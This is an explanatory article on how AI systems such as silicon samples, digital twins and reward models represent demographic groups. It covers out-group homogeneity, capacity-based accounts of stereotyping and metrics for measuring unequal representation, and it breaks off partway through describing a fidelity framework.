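# How AI models of people represent different demographic groups

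## What does it mean for an AI system to model a group of people?

Many AI systems now predict what people think, want or will do. Some fill in surveys in place of human respondents, some imitate an individual customer, and others learn from people's choices what a chatbot should say. Such a system models a group of people when membership of the group changes its prediction. For example, it might predict a different answer for a 70-year-old than for a 20-year-old, or for a Catholic than for a Muslim. These groups are mostly demographic, meaning that their members share an age band, sex, race, religion, level of education, political party or country.

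An AI system can learn to model a group, such as Catholics, without an engineer writing rules about it, because systems that learn from text or records of human choices absorb the regularities in that material. Researchers usually find out what a system has learned about a group by asking it questions and comparing its answers with those of real members. A system can do well in that comparison on average and still represent one group in much finer detail than another. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which raises the question of whether AI systems also represent some groups as more uniform than others, and which ones.

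### Four kinds of model

The most studied case is persona prompting, in which a user tells a large language model to answer as a person with stated attributes. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue any text a user gives it. A snack company that wants to know how retired teachers would react to a new wrapper can enter descriptions of 200 retired teachers and collect 200 answers in a few minutes. Researchers call such a set of answers a silicon sample.

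A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's record and earlier answers. A supermarket might build one from a long interview with a shopper and two years of her questionnaire answers, then ask the twin about a new loyalty card instead of her.

To train a chatbot, its maker shows people two answers to the same question, records which one they prefer, and trains a second model to predict those preferences. This reward model, which the chatbot's users don't see, then scores the chatbot's answers during further training. If the people comparing answers prefer brisk replies to a question about arranging a funeral, the chatbot learns to answer such questions briskly. The training data may never mention a group, but if most of these people are young and live in cities, the reward model largely represents their preferences rather than those of people in general.

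Finally, an assistant can form a running guess about its user. For example, a user might ask for a Christmas lunch menu and mention that it will be 35°C outside. The assistant might suggest cold prawns, which makes sense if the user is Australian, though neither has mentioned Australia.

A person whom a model gets wrong can object in only some of these cases. The user with the prawns can say that she lives in Brazil and does not eat shellfish, but the retired teachers cannot object because they do not know that anyone has asked a question on their behalf.

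### How a persona prompt works

Suppose a researcher wants to know what Americans think about spending on buses. An invented prompt for the purpose could read:

> You are a 67-year-old Black woman from rural Georgia. You finished high school, go to church every week and vote Democratic. Should the government spend more on buses, less, or about the same? Reply with one of these options.

The model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text before it. "More" might get 70 percent, "about the same" 25 and "less" 5. Changing "Democratic" to "Republican" changes these probabilities, because the two words appeared in different contexts in the training text. The probabilities change again when developers train a raw language model further to turn it into a helpful assistant. The researcher can read the probabilities directly, or let the program draw an answer at random in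 proportion to them. After repeating this for a thousand descriptions, the researcher has a table that looks just like survey results.

The prompt describes this woman only by categories she shares with many others, so the model can only draw on stereotypes, meaning beliefs about a group that are used to predict its members. These beliefs may be accurate or badly wrong. Individuating information is what is known about a person beyond group membership, such as earlier choices or answers, and digital twins consist largely of it. If the prompt included the fact that she spoke against a new bus route at a council meeting last year, that should outweigh many of the categories.

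### Where silicon samples came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They proposed that a model contains many biases, each resembling those of some part of the population, and that a suitable description of a person brings out the matching one. Most discussion at the time treated bias as a single fault of the whole model. Bringing out the matching bias depends on what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within a range of human sub-populations.

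Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones, and they should be able to infer the supposed author's background from a text. The text should follow naturally, in form, tone and content, from the description of the author given to the model. The relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior should match those in human data. The researchers gave no numerical threshold for any of these criteria and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

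The sampling part answers an obvious objection, which is that the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country. Let *V* be a vote and *B* a backstory, a short description of a voter. The overall share of votes is then

*P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)*,

summed over all backstories. A language model left to itself would supply both terms, and its *P(B)*, the mix of people, would be skewed toward those who write online. So the researchers took the backstories from a nationally representative survey, the American National Election Studies, and used the model only for *P(V | B)*, how a person with a given backstory votes. This repairs the mix of people. It does nothing for a model that has the wrong idea of how some of those people think, and that second kind of error is the one that matters for the representation of groups.

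In one test, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, each based on the backstory of a real survey respondent. About 2,900 people then judged these lists alongside the respondents' own, and thought 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's were written by humans. In another test, GPT-3 predicted votes in three presidential elections and agreed with the real respondent 85 to 89 percent of the time.

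That second figure probably owes much to the party label, because the backstories included each respondent's party and ideology. Agreement was 97 percent for strong partisans but only 53 to 62 percent, not far above chance, for pure independents, whose party label doesn't help predict their vote. Argyle and colleagues rightly point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. They counted any probability above one half as a Republican vote, so the person-by-person comparison tested which way each persona leaned, but not whether the model captured the spread of opinion among people with the same description. They claimed algorithmic fidelity only for groups, not for individuals.

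### Who uses them in 2026

Commercial products have gone further than that claim. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto, raised $200 million in July 2026 to build twins of consumers. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of these twins in autumn 2025 to study how to get patients to take their medicine. By its own measurement, Simile is 85 to 99 percent accurate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a method, developed with Colgate-Palmolive, that has a model react to a product idea in its own words and then converts the text into a rating. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method reproduced the human ranking of the ideas with about 90 percent of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. Political campaigns are a likely next market.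 *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses simulated focus groups with hundreds or thousands of invented voters of every age, ethnicity and religion.

Established pollsters also use simulated respondents, but more cautiously. Gallup works with Simile and has built agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, reports that early results were close enough to human answers to justify continuing, particularly on topics close to those covered in the interviews, but that Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates. YouGov sells access to twins that each correspond to one member of its panel and lets clients check the output against a quick survey of real people. It says the product cannot replace studies that track opinion over time. Both companies own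 large human panels, so they have a business reason to set these limits.

The profession draws the line in roughly the same place. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) distinguish between testing a questionnaire on a model before people see it, filling gaps in human data, and replacing human respondents altogether. They consider the last especially risky. (Marlar, of Gallup, co-chaired the task force, so the two positions are not independent.) They also avoid the phrase "synthetic samples", because the output is an estimate of what certain people would say, not a sample of them. Synthetic answers are most tempting for populations that are expensive to reach, and Rothschild and colleagues suspect that the answers are least accurate for those same populations.

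### How people see groups they do not belong to

Psychologists were studying uneven perception of groups decades before people could prompt language models. A person's in-group is a group they belong to, and an out-group is one they don't. The out-group homogeneity effect is the tendency to see members of an out-group as more alike than members of one's own group.

*Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996) reviews early research on how people judge variability within groups. Quattrone and Jones (1980) used the simplest measure, asking people to rate a whole group on a scale, for example from "almost all are alike" to "all are completely different". Someone who thinks a group is uniform will more readily conclude from one member's behavior what the rest are like.

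Patricia Linville and her colleagues wanted something closer to a statistical distribution, so they asked people to imagine a hundred members of a group and place them along a scale, such as six steps from very introverted to very extroverted. The chance that two members picked at random land on different steps is then 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of members on each step. Someone who puts 80 members on one step and 20 on the next gets 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. An even spread over all six steps gives 0.83. Linville's team found the effect between age groups, and other researchers found it for sex, race, college major and political orientation.

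The effect is real but less consistent than its name suggests. Devos and colleagues excluded studies that found no difference from their overview, so it cannot show how often the effect occurs. How much people think a group's members vary also appears to be unrelated to how strongly they apply the group's stereotype, so a group can look uniform on one measure and varied on the other. Sometimes the effect reverses, and people see their own group as the more uniform one, especially when they identify strongly with it and the trait is part of what the group stands for. *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* reports an experiment in which participants also generalized unevenly. They held one out-group member's bad behavior against all the others but gave the others no credit for good behavior.

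People tend to see their own group as more varied than other groups. The most common explanation is that they meet more members of their own group, in more situations, and so see more of its variety. In *An Information Sampling Explanation for the In-Group Heterogeneity Effect*, Konovalova and Le Mens (2020) used computer simulations to show that this difference in the amount of information is enough to produce the effect, even in a perfectly rational observer.

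*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) summarizes a rival line of research, in which how uniform a group seems depends on the group being viewed as well as on the viewer. Members of dominant groups see out-groups as more uniform than their own group, as the classic effect predicts, but members of subordinate groups see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. Both therefore tend to see the lower-status group as more uniform. This perception may be partly accurate. Guinote et al. (2002) gave some groups power over others, let them interact, and had both the participants and outside observers rate them. The results suggest that members of the powerful groups really did vary more in their behavior, perhaps because they had more freedom to.

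### What "out-group" can mean for a machine

A language model has no age, race or religion and did not grow up among a particular group of people, so an explanation that depends on the observer's own group membership does not directly apply to it. The status explanation might apply, because a view that most writers share will appear throughout their writing. Lee and colleagues found a pattern of this sort in the 2023 version of ChatGPT, whose short texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans resembled one another more than its texts about White Americans did.

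The word "out-group" is still useful for machines, but it covers three different situations.

A model's training text may contain little writing by members of a group. Subsistence farmers and the very old, for example, write little online.

A group may also be described mostly by others. Prisoners appear in many court reports, crime novels and television scripts, but hardly any of these were written by prisoners. A model may therefore describe prisoners fluently and in detail, but only as outsiders see them. More text of the same kind would not help and could make the problem worse, whereas almost any honest text helps when a group is missing from the training data.

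In the remaining sense, the model describes a group from the viewpoint of an identity given in the prompt, which may be opposed to that group. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 write as a strong Democrat, one of its lists for Republicans began with "ignorant" and "racist". Writing as a strong Republican, it described Democrats as socialists and atheists. These lists are unfair to the people they describe, but they may imitate partisans accurately, since human partisans write such lists too. The right comparison for the Democrat's list is how real Democrats talk about Republicans. For a group that is rarely heard or is described mostly by others, the right comparison is what its members say about themselves.

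The same group can be an out-group in one of these senses and not in another. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a September report from the Pew Research Center, that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and for Black adults. The errors for these two groups probably have different causes.

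## Why would a model represent some groups more coarsely than others?

An observer can form a crude picture of a group because of hostility toward the group, too little evidence about it, or too little capacity to store that evidence. The last two affect even an observer who isn't hostile to any group and makes the best possible use of the evidence and capacity available.

### Scarce evidence

Suppose a waiter wants to know how generously each of his customers tips. Locals and tourists are equally generous on average, and generosity has a true variance of 1 within each group. A single tip is a poor guide to a customer's generosity because it also depends on their mood and the coins in their pocket, which add noise with a variance of 4. The waiter has seen each local tip 16 times and each tourist only once.

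His best estimate for a person starts at the group's average and moves part of the way toward that person's own average tip. With *n* observations, the best fraction to move is 1/(1 + 4/*n*), which is 0.8 for locals and 0.2 for tourists. A tourist who tips €5 more than average therefore gets an estimate only €1 above average, since one large tip is mostly luck. The locals' average tips have a variance of 1 + 4/16 = 1.25, so his estimates for them have a variance of 0.8² × 1.25 = 0.8. For tourists, the variance of his estimates is 0.2² × 5 = 0.2. His estimates therefore have four times the variance for locals as for tourists, although the two groups vary equally.

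The waiter goes wrong only if he mistakes the spread of his estimates for the spread of the people. He remains unsure about each person, with a leftover variance of 0.2 for a local and 0.8 for a tourist, and adding this to the variance of his estimates gives 1 for both groups. A researcher with a silicon sample can make the same mistake by taking the most probable answer for each persona. This discards the uncertainty, so the personas whose answers the model is least able to predict tend to look most alike. Drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities keeps the uncertainty, provided the probabilities are right.

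The waiter has met many tourists but seen little of each. An observer may also have met very few members of a group, which is the case Konovalova and Le Mens studied. Two people picked at random from a group are often similar. If a trait follows a bell curve, the standard estimate of its variance from two people falls below the true value 68 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for twenty people. The estimate is right on average because an occasional very different pair offsets the many similar ones, but most people who have met only two members will think the group more uniform than it is. In Konovalova and Le Mens's simulations, the effect appeared under a wide range of assumptions about how people judge variety from experience.

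People also decide when to stop gathering evidence about a group. In *Small sample size and group homogeneity*, Ziegler and Fiedler had participants form impressions of groups from samples of traits. Participants stopped sampling sooner when the traits were negative and extreme, and this affected their final judgment of the group. So a bad first impression can lead people to gather less evidence, which keeps the impression crude.

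### Limited room

More evidence does not help an observer who has too few categories to sort it into. *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (Fryer and Jackson, 2008) describes an employer who has met 100 workers, 90 of them White and 10 Black. Half of each group is highly skilled. The employer can see each worker's skill, but she has only three mental categories for four kinds of worker, so she groups them to make the workers within each category as similar as possible.

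The employer's best choice is to separate skilled from unskilled White workers and group all ten Black workers together. If skill counts as 0 or 1, each of those ten is half a point from the category's average, for a total error of 5. Merging the unskilled workers of both races would give an error of 9, and merging all the White workers, 45. The employer therefore judges White applicants by their skill but Black applicants by their race, so a skilled Black applicant looks average to her. Fryer and Jackson add that Black workers who expect this have less reason to acquire skills, which makes the employer's crude category more accurate over time.

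The example works only because race matters to the employer for some other purpose, such as social life. If predicting skill were worth more than 1.8 times as much to her as predicting race, she would do better to sort everyone by skill first. More contact with a group does not reliably fix the problem either. Fryer and Jackson found that when a group becomes a larger share of the population and nothing else changes, predictions about it can become less accurate, because the best set of categories sometimes changes in surprising ways.

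### The information bottleneck

Taylor-Davies and Quillien (2025), in *An information bottleneck view of social stereotype use*, measure the capacity of a limited memory in bits, which is less rigid than a fixed number of categories. They use mutual information, *I(A;B)*, the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Learning the result of a fair coin toss, for example, provides one bit.

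Let *X* be everything an observer sees about a person, *Z* the compressed note that the observer keeps, and *Y* what the person does next. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding notes that

maximize *I(Y;Z)* subject to *I(X;Z) ≤ C*.

The note should contain as much as possible about the person's future behavior, while containing no more than *C* bits about what the observer saw. An observer with *C* = 0 writes the same note about everybody, and one with a very large *C* can keep every detail. Between these extremes, the observer does best by writing the same note for people whose records lead to nearly the same forecast, which discards the differences between them.

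Taylor-Davies and Quillien applied this to a simulated population of three groups whose members choose among three fruits. Each group has its own average preferences. Members' preferences vary around their group's average, and their choices follow their preferences with some noise. The observer sees each person's group label and 15 earlier choices, and has to predict the next one. Storing the label takes at most 1.6 bits, because there are only three groups. The 15 choices, which are the individuating information, can need more memory. They can add up to 136 different tallies, so an exact record could take up to 7.1 bits.

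The label's usefulness depends on ρ, the variance of preferences within groups divided by the variance between groups. At ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation within groups is only a tenth of the standard deviation between them, so knowing a person's label is nearly enough to know their preferences. At ρ = 1, the two standard deviations are equal, and the label is much less informative.

For each value of ρ, Taylor-Davies and Quillien generated 50 populations and calculated the best notes at many levels of capacity. They then compared the share of the label's information that survived in the notes with the share of the choice history's. The best observer relied most on labels when ρ was close to zero and capacity was moderate. With almost no capacity, the notes contained little about either. As capacity grew, the observer recorded the label first, because it took little capacity to store and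 predicted a lot, and added the individual history only when there was capacity left over.

This result bears on an old dispute among psychologists about why people stereotype. Some argue that stereotypes save mental effort, citing experiments in which people stereotype more when another task keeps them busy. Others argue that people think in group categories when the categories fit real differences that matter for their goals. Both explanations hold in the simulation, where heavy reliance on labels requires both limited capacity and labels that predict behavior. But the simulation had no human participants. The closest human evidence comes from two experiments in *Rational Compression In Choice Prediction* (Taylor-Davies and Lucas, 2024), which found that people do weigh the effort of remembering details about others against the value of those details, but not optimally.

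### Why the rarer group looks more uniform

So far every group gets the same treatment. To produce an out-group homogeneity effect, Taylor-Davies and Quillien ran a second simulation with two equally varied groups. One was the "in-group" only because the observer met its members more often, and the observer did not belong to it.

The observer still saw 15 choices for each person in both groups, whereas the waiter had less evidence about each tourist. Only the detail in the notes can differ between the groups. Taylor-Davies and Quillien reconstructed the preferences of 10,000 people per group from the notes, then divided the in-group's variance by the out-group's. A ratio above 1 means that the out-group looks more uniform.

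The ratio rose steeply as capacity increased from zero, peaked at a moderately low level, and then fell toward a constant. With almost no capacity, the observer represents both groups coarsely. It uses the first additional capacity for detail about the in-group, because that detail improves predictions more often. If nine out of ten encounters are with in-group members, extra detail about them improves nine times as many predictions as the same detail about the out-group. With still more capacity, the observer can represent both groups in detail. The peak was higher when the observer met the out-group less often. When the observer met both groups equally often, the effect disappeared at every level of capacity.

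The measure has the same weakness as the waiter's estimates. It counts the spread of the observer's best guesses but leaves out the uncertainty around each guess, so an observer who tracked that uncertainty would not have to conclude that the out-group is uniform. The simulation does show that the observer is less able to tell out-group members apart.

Like the sampling account, Taylor-Davies and Quillien assume that people meet members of their own group more often. If the sampling account is right and the problem is a small sample, more evidence about the out-group will fix it, even if the observer keeps learning about the in-group too. But if the problem is limited capacity, as Taylor-Davies and Quillien propose, doubling the evidence about both groups would not change the observer's priorities.

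In an older account that also concerns storage, *Differential Processing of In-Group and Out-Group Information* (Ostrom, Carpenter and colleagues, 1993) proposed that people organize what they learn about their own group by person, and what they learn about other groups by attribute. A singer might remember that Anna in her own choir is a nurse who climbs, but remember of a rival choir only that it has some nurses and some climbers. Three experiments supported this idea. Participants recalled equal amounts about both groups, but they could still have stored less about the out-group, because a person can remember just as many facts about a group without remembering whom each fact describes. Knowing that somebody in the rival choir climbs is little help in predicting what a particular member will do.

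### From coarse perception to favoritism

Failing to tell people apart can also lead to treating them worse. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019) simulated 1,000 agents who each played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with ten neighbors. An agent who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3. Each agent scores more in any single round by defecting, or refusing to cooperate, but two agents who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. The agents belonged to two groups that differed only in a visible tag.

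Each agent learned two probabilities from experience: *p*, the chance that a partner cooperates when the agent does, and *q*, the chance that the partner cooperates when the agent defects. The agent cooperated if 3*p* − 1 was greater than 3*q*. Both probabilities started at one half, so every agent began by defecting. After five defections that earned nothing, *q* fell to 1/7, low enough for the agent to cooperate. When agents kept separate estimates for every partner, cooperation settled at about 84 percent, both within and between groups.

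Montrey and Shultz then had each agent keep a single pair of estimates for the whole out-group, as if it were one person. Cooperation with the out-group at first rose even faster, because defections by several neighbors all lowered the same *q*, but then it collapsed. When one out-group neighbor defected, perhaps by accident, the agent lowered its estimate for the whole group and stopped cooperating with the others as well. This looked like unprovoked hostility to the others, so they retaliated against the agent and its group, and the retaliation spread. The agents ended up strongly favoring their own group, although the groups were arbitrary and no agent had started with a preference for either.

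Dividing the population into more groups reduced the favoritism, because fewer of an agent's neighbors shared a group and each breakdown affected fewer of them. Raising the rewards of cooperation also reduced it. Having fewer neighbors helped when there were twenty groups, but with only two groups, even cutting the number to three made little difference.

Whether coarse perception leads to favoritism also depends on how people learn about one another. An earlier paper, *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012), modeled players who rely on reputations and assign a single reputation to the whole out-group. When players had to assign reputations by the same rules in both groups, only full cooperation survived. For AI, Montrey and Shultz's result matters mainly where a system acts on a running record of how people behave,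 such as a marketplace's fraud filter that keeps one score for all sellers from a country. It matters less for a persona that answers a survey, because there is nobody to retaliate against.

### Does this apply to language models?

Language models compress what they learn from. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the same two quantities as the fruit simulation, taking the preceding text as *X*, the following text as *Y* and the model's internal state as *Z*. As a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) was trained, its internal states first gained information about the following text. Then they slowly lost information about the preceding text that did not help with prediction, and approached the limit of efficient compression. A model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but not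 the second. Earlier researchers had disputed whether networks generally go through the second phase, but the paper found that finished models from several developers also ended up near the limit. Its measurements cover only single words and short runs of words, so they cannot show whether a model has discarded more detail about one group of people than about another.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how a language model divides its capacity. The researchers trained models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of invented people, then tested them on facts such as a person's birthplace. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after each one appeared about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when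 the share exceeded 30 percent.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. Training reduces the average error over all the text, so it allocates the model's limited capacity where that reduces the average most. A fact that appears too rarely gets none, and training longer on the same mixture does not change the fact's share of the text. In theory, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/*M*^(α+1), where *M* is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the error on web text falls as capacity grows. In their experiments the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern for Wikipedia facts in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using page views as a stand-in for frequency.

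As in the second fruit simulation, frequent material takes priority, but here a rare fact is missing rather than blurred. A model that had learned nothing specific about Amish dairy farmers would have to answer from what it had learned about farmers or about the Amish. However, facts about individuals differ from the range of opinion within a group, and the same thresholds may not apply to both.

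This kind of shortage is less plausible in a large model, at least for most large groups. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which models stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters could hold about 24 bits for every person alive, if it held nothing else. Such a model very likely has room for the differences among Catholics. A shortage is more plausible for combinations of categories, which quickly become rare as attributes are added. A persona prompt can easily list five attributes. If they are unrelated and each applies to a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 has all five.

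The prompt often limits detail more than the model does, because a persona prompt usually includes no individual history like the 15 fruit choices. This doesn't necessarily make the group look uniform, since a model that accurately represents how 67-year-old churchgoers in rural Georgia differ could still spread its probabilities correctly over their answers. With a digital twin, the model's ability to use individual history starts to matter.

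Text that outsiders have written poses a problem that no amount of capacity can solve. Information theory has a rule for this, the data-processing inequality. If a model learns about a group's members only through a body of text, then

*I(members; model) ≤ I(members; text)*.

The model cannot contain more information about a group's members than the text does. Suppose the waiter wrote a memoir that made every customer exactly as generous as his best estimate of them. The tourists' generosity in the memoir would have a variance of 0.2. A model that learned the memoir perfectly would also arrive at 0.2, and a larger model would only get closer to that figure. Human observers, limited by their own evidence and memory, have already compressed the information about the people they describe, and the model learns from those compressed descriptions.

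If limited capacity is the main cause of unequal detail, larger models should represent rare groups better and the gap should narrow. If the main cause is that outsiders wrote much of the text about these groups, the gap should persist as models grow, unless developers add text written by members. Lee and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote more uniform texts about minorities, but they tested only one model at one time, so their result fits either explanation.

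The capacity theory also assumes that the observer knows the true distribution of preferences in every group, because Taylor-Davies and Quillien set out to model how people use stereotypes rather than how stereotypes form. Their observer can lose detail from an accurate belief but can't acquire a false one. The theory can therefore explain why a group looks too uniform, but not why observers get its average wrong, for instance by overestimating how religious or criminal most of its members are.

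The observer in the simulation also doesn't belong to any group, so it has no motive to favor one. People who identify with a group may see outsiders more negatively or exaggerate how different they are, and Taylor-Davies and Quillien acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for such motives. A language model can still pick up the effects of these motives from text written by people who have them.

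## How can unequal representation be measured?

A model that has stored too little detail about a group is likely to portray its members as too similar. A model that learned about the group from outsiders may also get the group's average opinion wrong. Researchers need to measure these errors separately, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Many studies don't compare groups. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups. Twenty-nine percent of the papers concluded that the models were representative. But 30 percent of those did not compare several groups, or subgroups within one, so they could not have shown that a model represents some groups worse than others.

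### Similarity between texts

Suppose a model has written 100 short texts about women and 100 about men. To see which set is more uniform, researchers usually run the texts through an encoder, a second model that turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. One can picture an embedding as an arrow, and the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

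If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of text *i*, scaled to length 1, the average similarity within a set of *n* texts is

*H* = Σ *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

summed over all *i* and *j* that differ. A higher *H* for women than for men would suggest homogeneity bias. Lee and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their study of ChatGPT.

*H* also depends on things other than meaning, such as text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, its first 20, and so on up to 150. With DeBERTa, an encoder not trained to compare sentences, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With one encoder trained for such comparisons, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with another it barely changed. So a group may look more uniform only because a chatbot writes longer texts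 about it.

Liu and Shu rate Lee and colleagues' study as vulnerable to this problem, but they did not test whether text length affected its result. As an easy check, they recommend replacing every text with a random one of the same length from the whole collection and recalculating *H*. Any difference between groups that remains comes from length. In their own data, the swap reproduced 81 percent of a difference between conservative and liberal Reddit users that Liu had reported in an earlier study.

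Encoders also learn from human text and can pick up its stereotypes. An encoder might place all texts about a minority close together, whatever the texts say. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) found mixed evidence of human-like bias in encoders and raised doubts about whether cosine similarity was a suitable measure for newer encoders.

Lee and Lai (2024) therefore avoided using an encoder in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*. They had GPT-4 complete sentences with a single word or expression, such as the sport that an American named Victoria or Tanisha is playing. They then calculated what psychologists call the probability of differentiation from GPT-4's answers, using the formula 1 − Σ*p*², which Linville's team had applied to human perceptions.

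Across 18 activities, from commuting to dreaming, the answers for White names were more varied than those for other names about half the time and less varied the other half. Lee and Lai suggest that the bias in the earlier study may have come from its encoder, but it may also lie in the style and topics of longer texts, which one-word answers leave out. The measure is also crude because it treats soccer and futsal as no more alike than soccer and chess.

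Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, found homogeneity bias again when they measured sentence similarity in six models. Differences in how uncertain the models were about the next word did not explain it. A claim that a model makes one group more uniform than another therefore needs to specify in what respect the group is more uniform.

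### Comparison with real people

Cosine similarity and the probability of differentiation can show that a model's texts about one group are more alike than its texts about another. Checking whether the model is wrong also requires answers from real people, because the members of one group may really be more alike.

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares a model's answers with two sets of human answers for each group. Members of the group answered for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. After deleting words that named the group, the researchers used embeddings or shared words to find the nearest answer in each set to each model answer. The model misportrays the group if its answers are closer on average to the nearest outsider's answer than to the nearest member's.

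They also calculated the average distance to all the answers in each set, which can mislead when a group is divided. Suppose half the farmers in a valley rate a planned dam 0 out of 10 and the other half rate it 10, while outsiders guess that every farmer would rate it 5. A model that answers 0 agrees exactly with half the farmers, yet its average distance is 5 from both the farmers' ratings and the outsiders' guesses. The distance to the nearest answer gives the right result here, 0 for farmers and 5 for outsiders. But a model that answered 0 every time would get a perfect score on that measure while leaving out every farmer who wants the dam.

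Measuring in the opposite direction, from each real person to the nearest simulated one, would reveal the missing farmers. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) did this with answers to 100 survey questions. They measured the distance from each person to the nearest simulated respondent and to the nearest other real person, then divided the 95th percentile of the first set of distances by the 95th percentile of the second. A result of 1 means the simulated respondents cover the population as well as a second human sample would.

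On American data from the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko wrote a program that drew each answer at random from the human answers to that question. It ignored every connection between answers, so it could produce an atheist who prays daily, yet it scored better, at 1.16. It had an advantage, since it used answers from the same people it was scored on. The distribution of its answers to each question matched the human one almost perfectly, so checking one question at a time would have missed the implausible combinations.

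### Measures for survey answers

Most surveys offer a fixed list of options, so researchers can compare answers without an encoder. When the options have an order, a common measure is the normalized earth mover's distance (nEMD). Let *P*ₖ be the share of people who chose one of the first *k* options, *Q*ₖ the same share for the model, and *K* the number of options. Then

nEMD = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ| / (*K* − 1),

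summed over *k* from 1 to *K* − 1. This is the amount of opinion that would have to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by how far it would have to move. On a four-step scale, turning a population that is entirely "very happy" into one that is entirely "quite happy" gives 1/3, and turning it into one that is entirely "not at all happy" gives 1. On a yes-or-no question, nEMD is simply the gap between the two shares of yes.

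Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Because it does not depend on the order of the options, it gives 1 in both happiness examples and is better suited to questions with unordered options, such as which party someone votes for.

For individual answers, researchers can use the Brier score, Σ(*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)², where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model assigned to option *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. For the earlier persona, the model assigned 70 percent to "more" spending on buses, 25 percent to "about the same" and 5 percent to "less". If the real woman says "more", the score is 0.3² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.155. If she says "less", it is 1.455. Lower scores are better, but a higher average for one group does not prove that the model represents it worse, because some people are harder to predict, as Argyle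 and colleagues found with political independents.

A model can also achieve a small distance without capturing how a group differs from the overall average. Simply using that average as the estimate for every group often does well, because most groups are not far from it. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found that, for Americans grouped by party, this baseline was as accurate as interviewing 11 people from the group. For twenty groups in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, it was as accurate as interviewing 36. A model that does no better than this baseline adds no information about the group for a researcher who already has the overall result.

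Another baseline, nearly as simple, estimates each European country's average answers from the averages of its neighbors. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) found it more accurate than every language-model method in the comparison.

None of these distances shows which group is more in favor of something. For that, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, used signed differences. They chose one side of the scale, such as the options in favor, and subtracted one group's share from another's:

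*c* = 100 × (share of group *g* − share of group *h*).

If 60 percent of women and 45 percent of men are in favor, the difference between them, *c*, is +15 percentage points. The analysis includes only pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least 5 points and by more than chance would explain. A model reproduces such a difference if its own difference passes the same test with the same sign. It reverses the difference if the sign is opposite, and otherwise misses it. Dividing the model's *c* by the human *c* gives the size of the error. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the model compresses the difference, and a ratio above 1 means the model exaggerates it.

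### The Population Fidelity framework

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, combined several of these ideas into one score. They divide a population into groups, and write *s*ᵢ for the real answers of group *i* and *m*ᵢ for the model's.

Accuracy measures how close each group's simulated answers are to its real ones:

accuracy = 1 − average of nEMD(*s*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ).

Adaptability measures whether the groups differ from one another by the right amount. It uses the distances between all pairs of groups:

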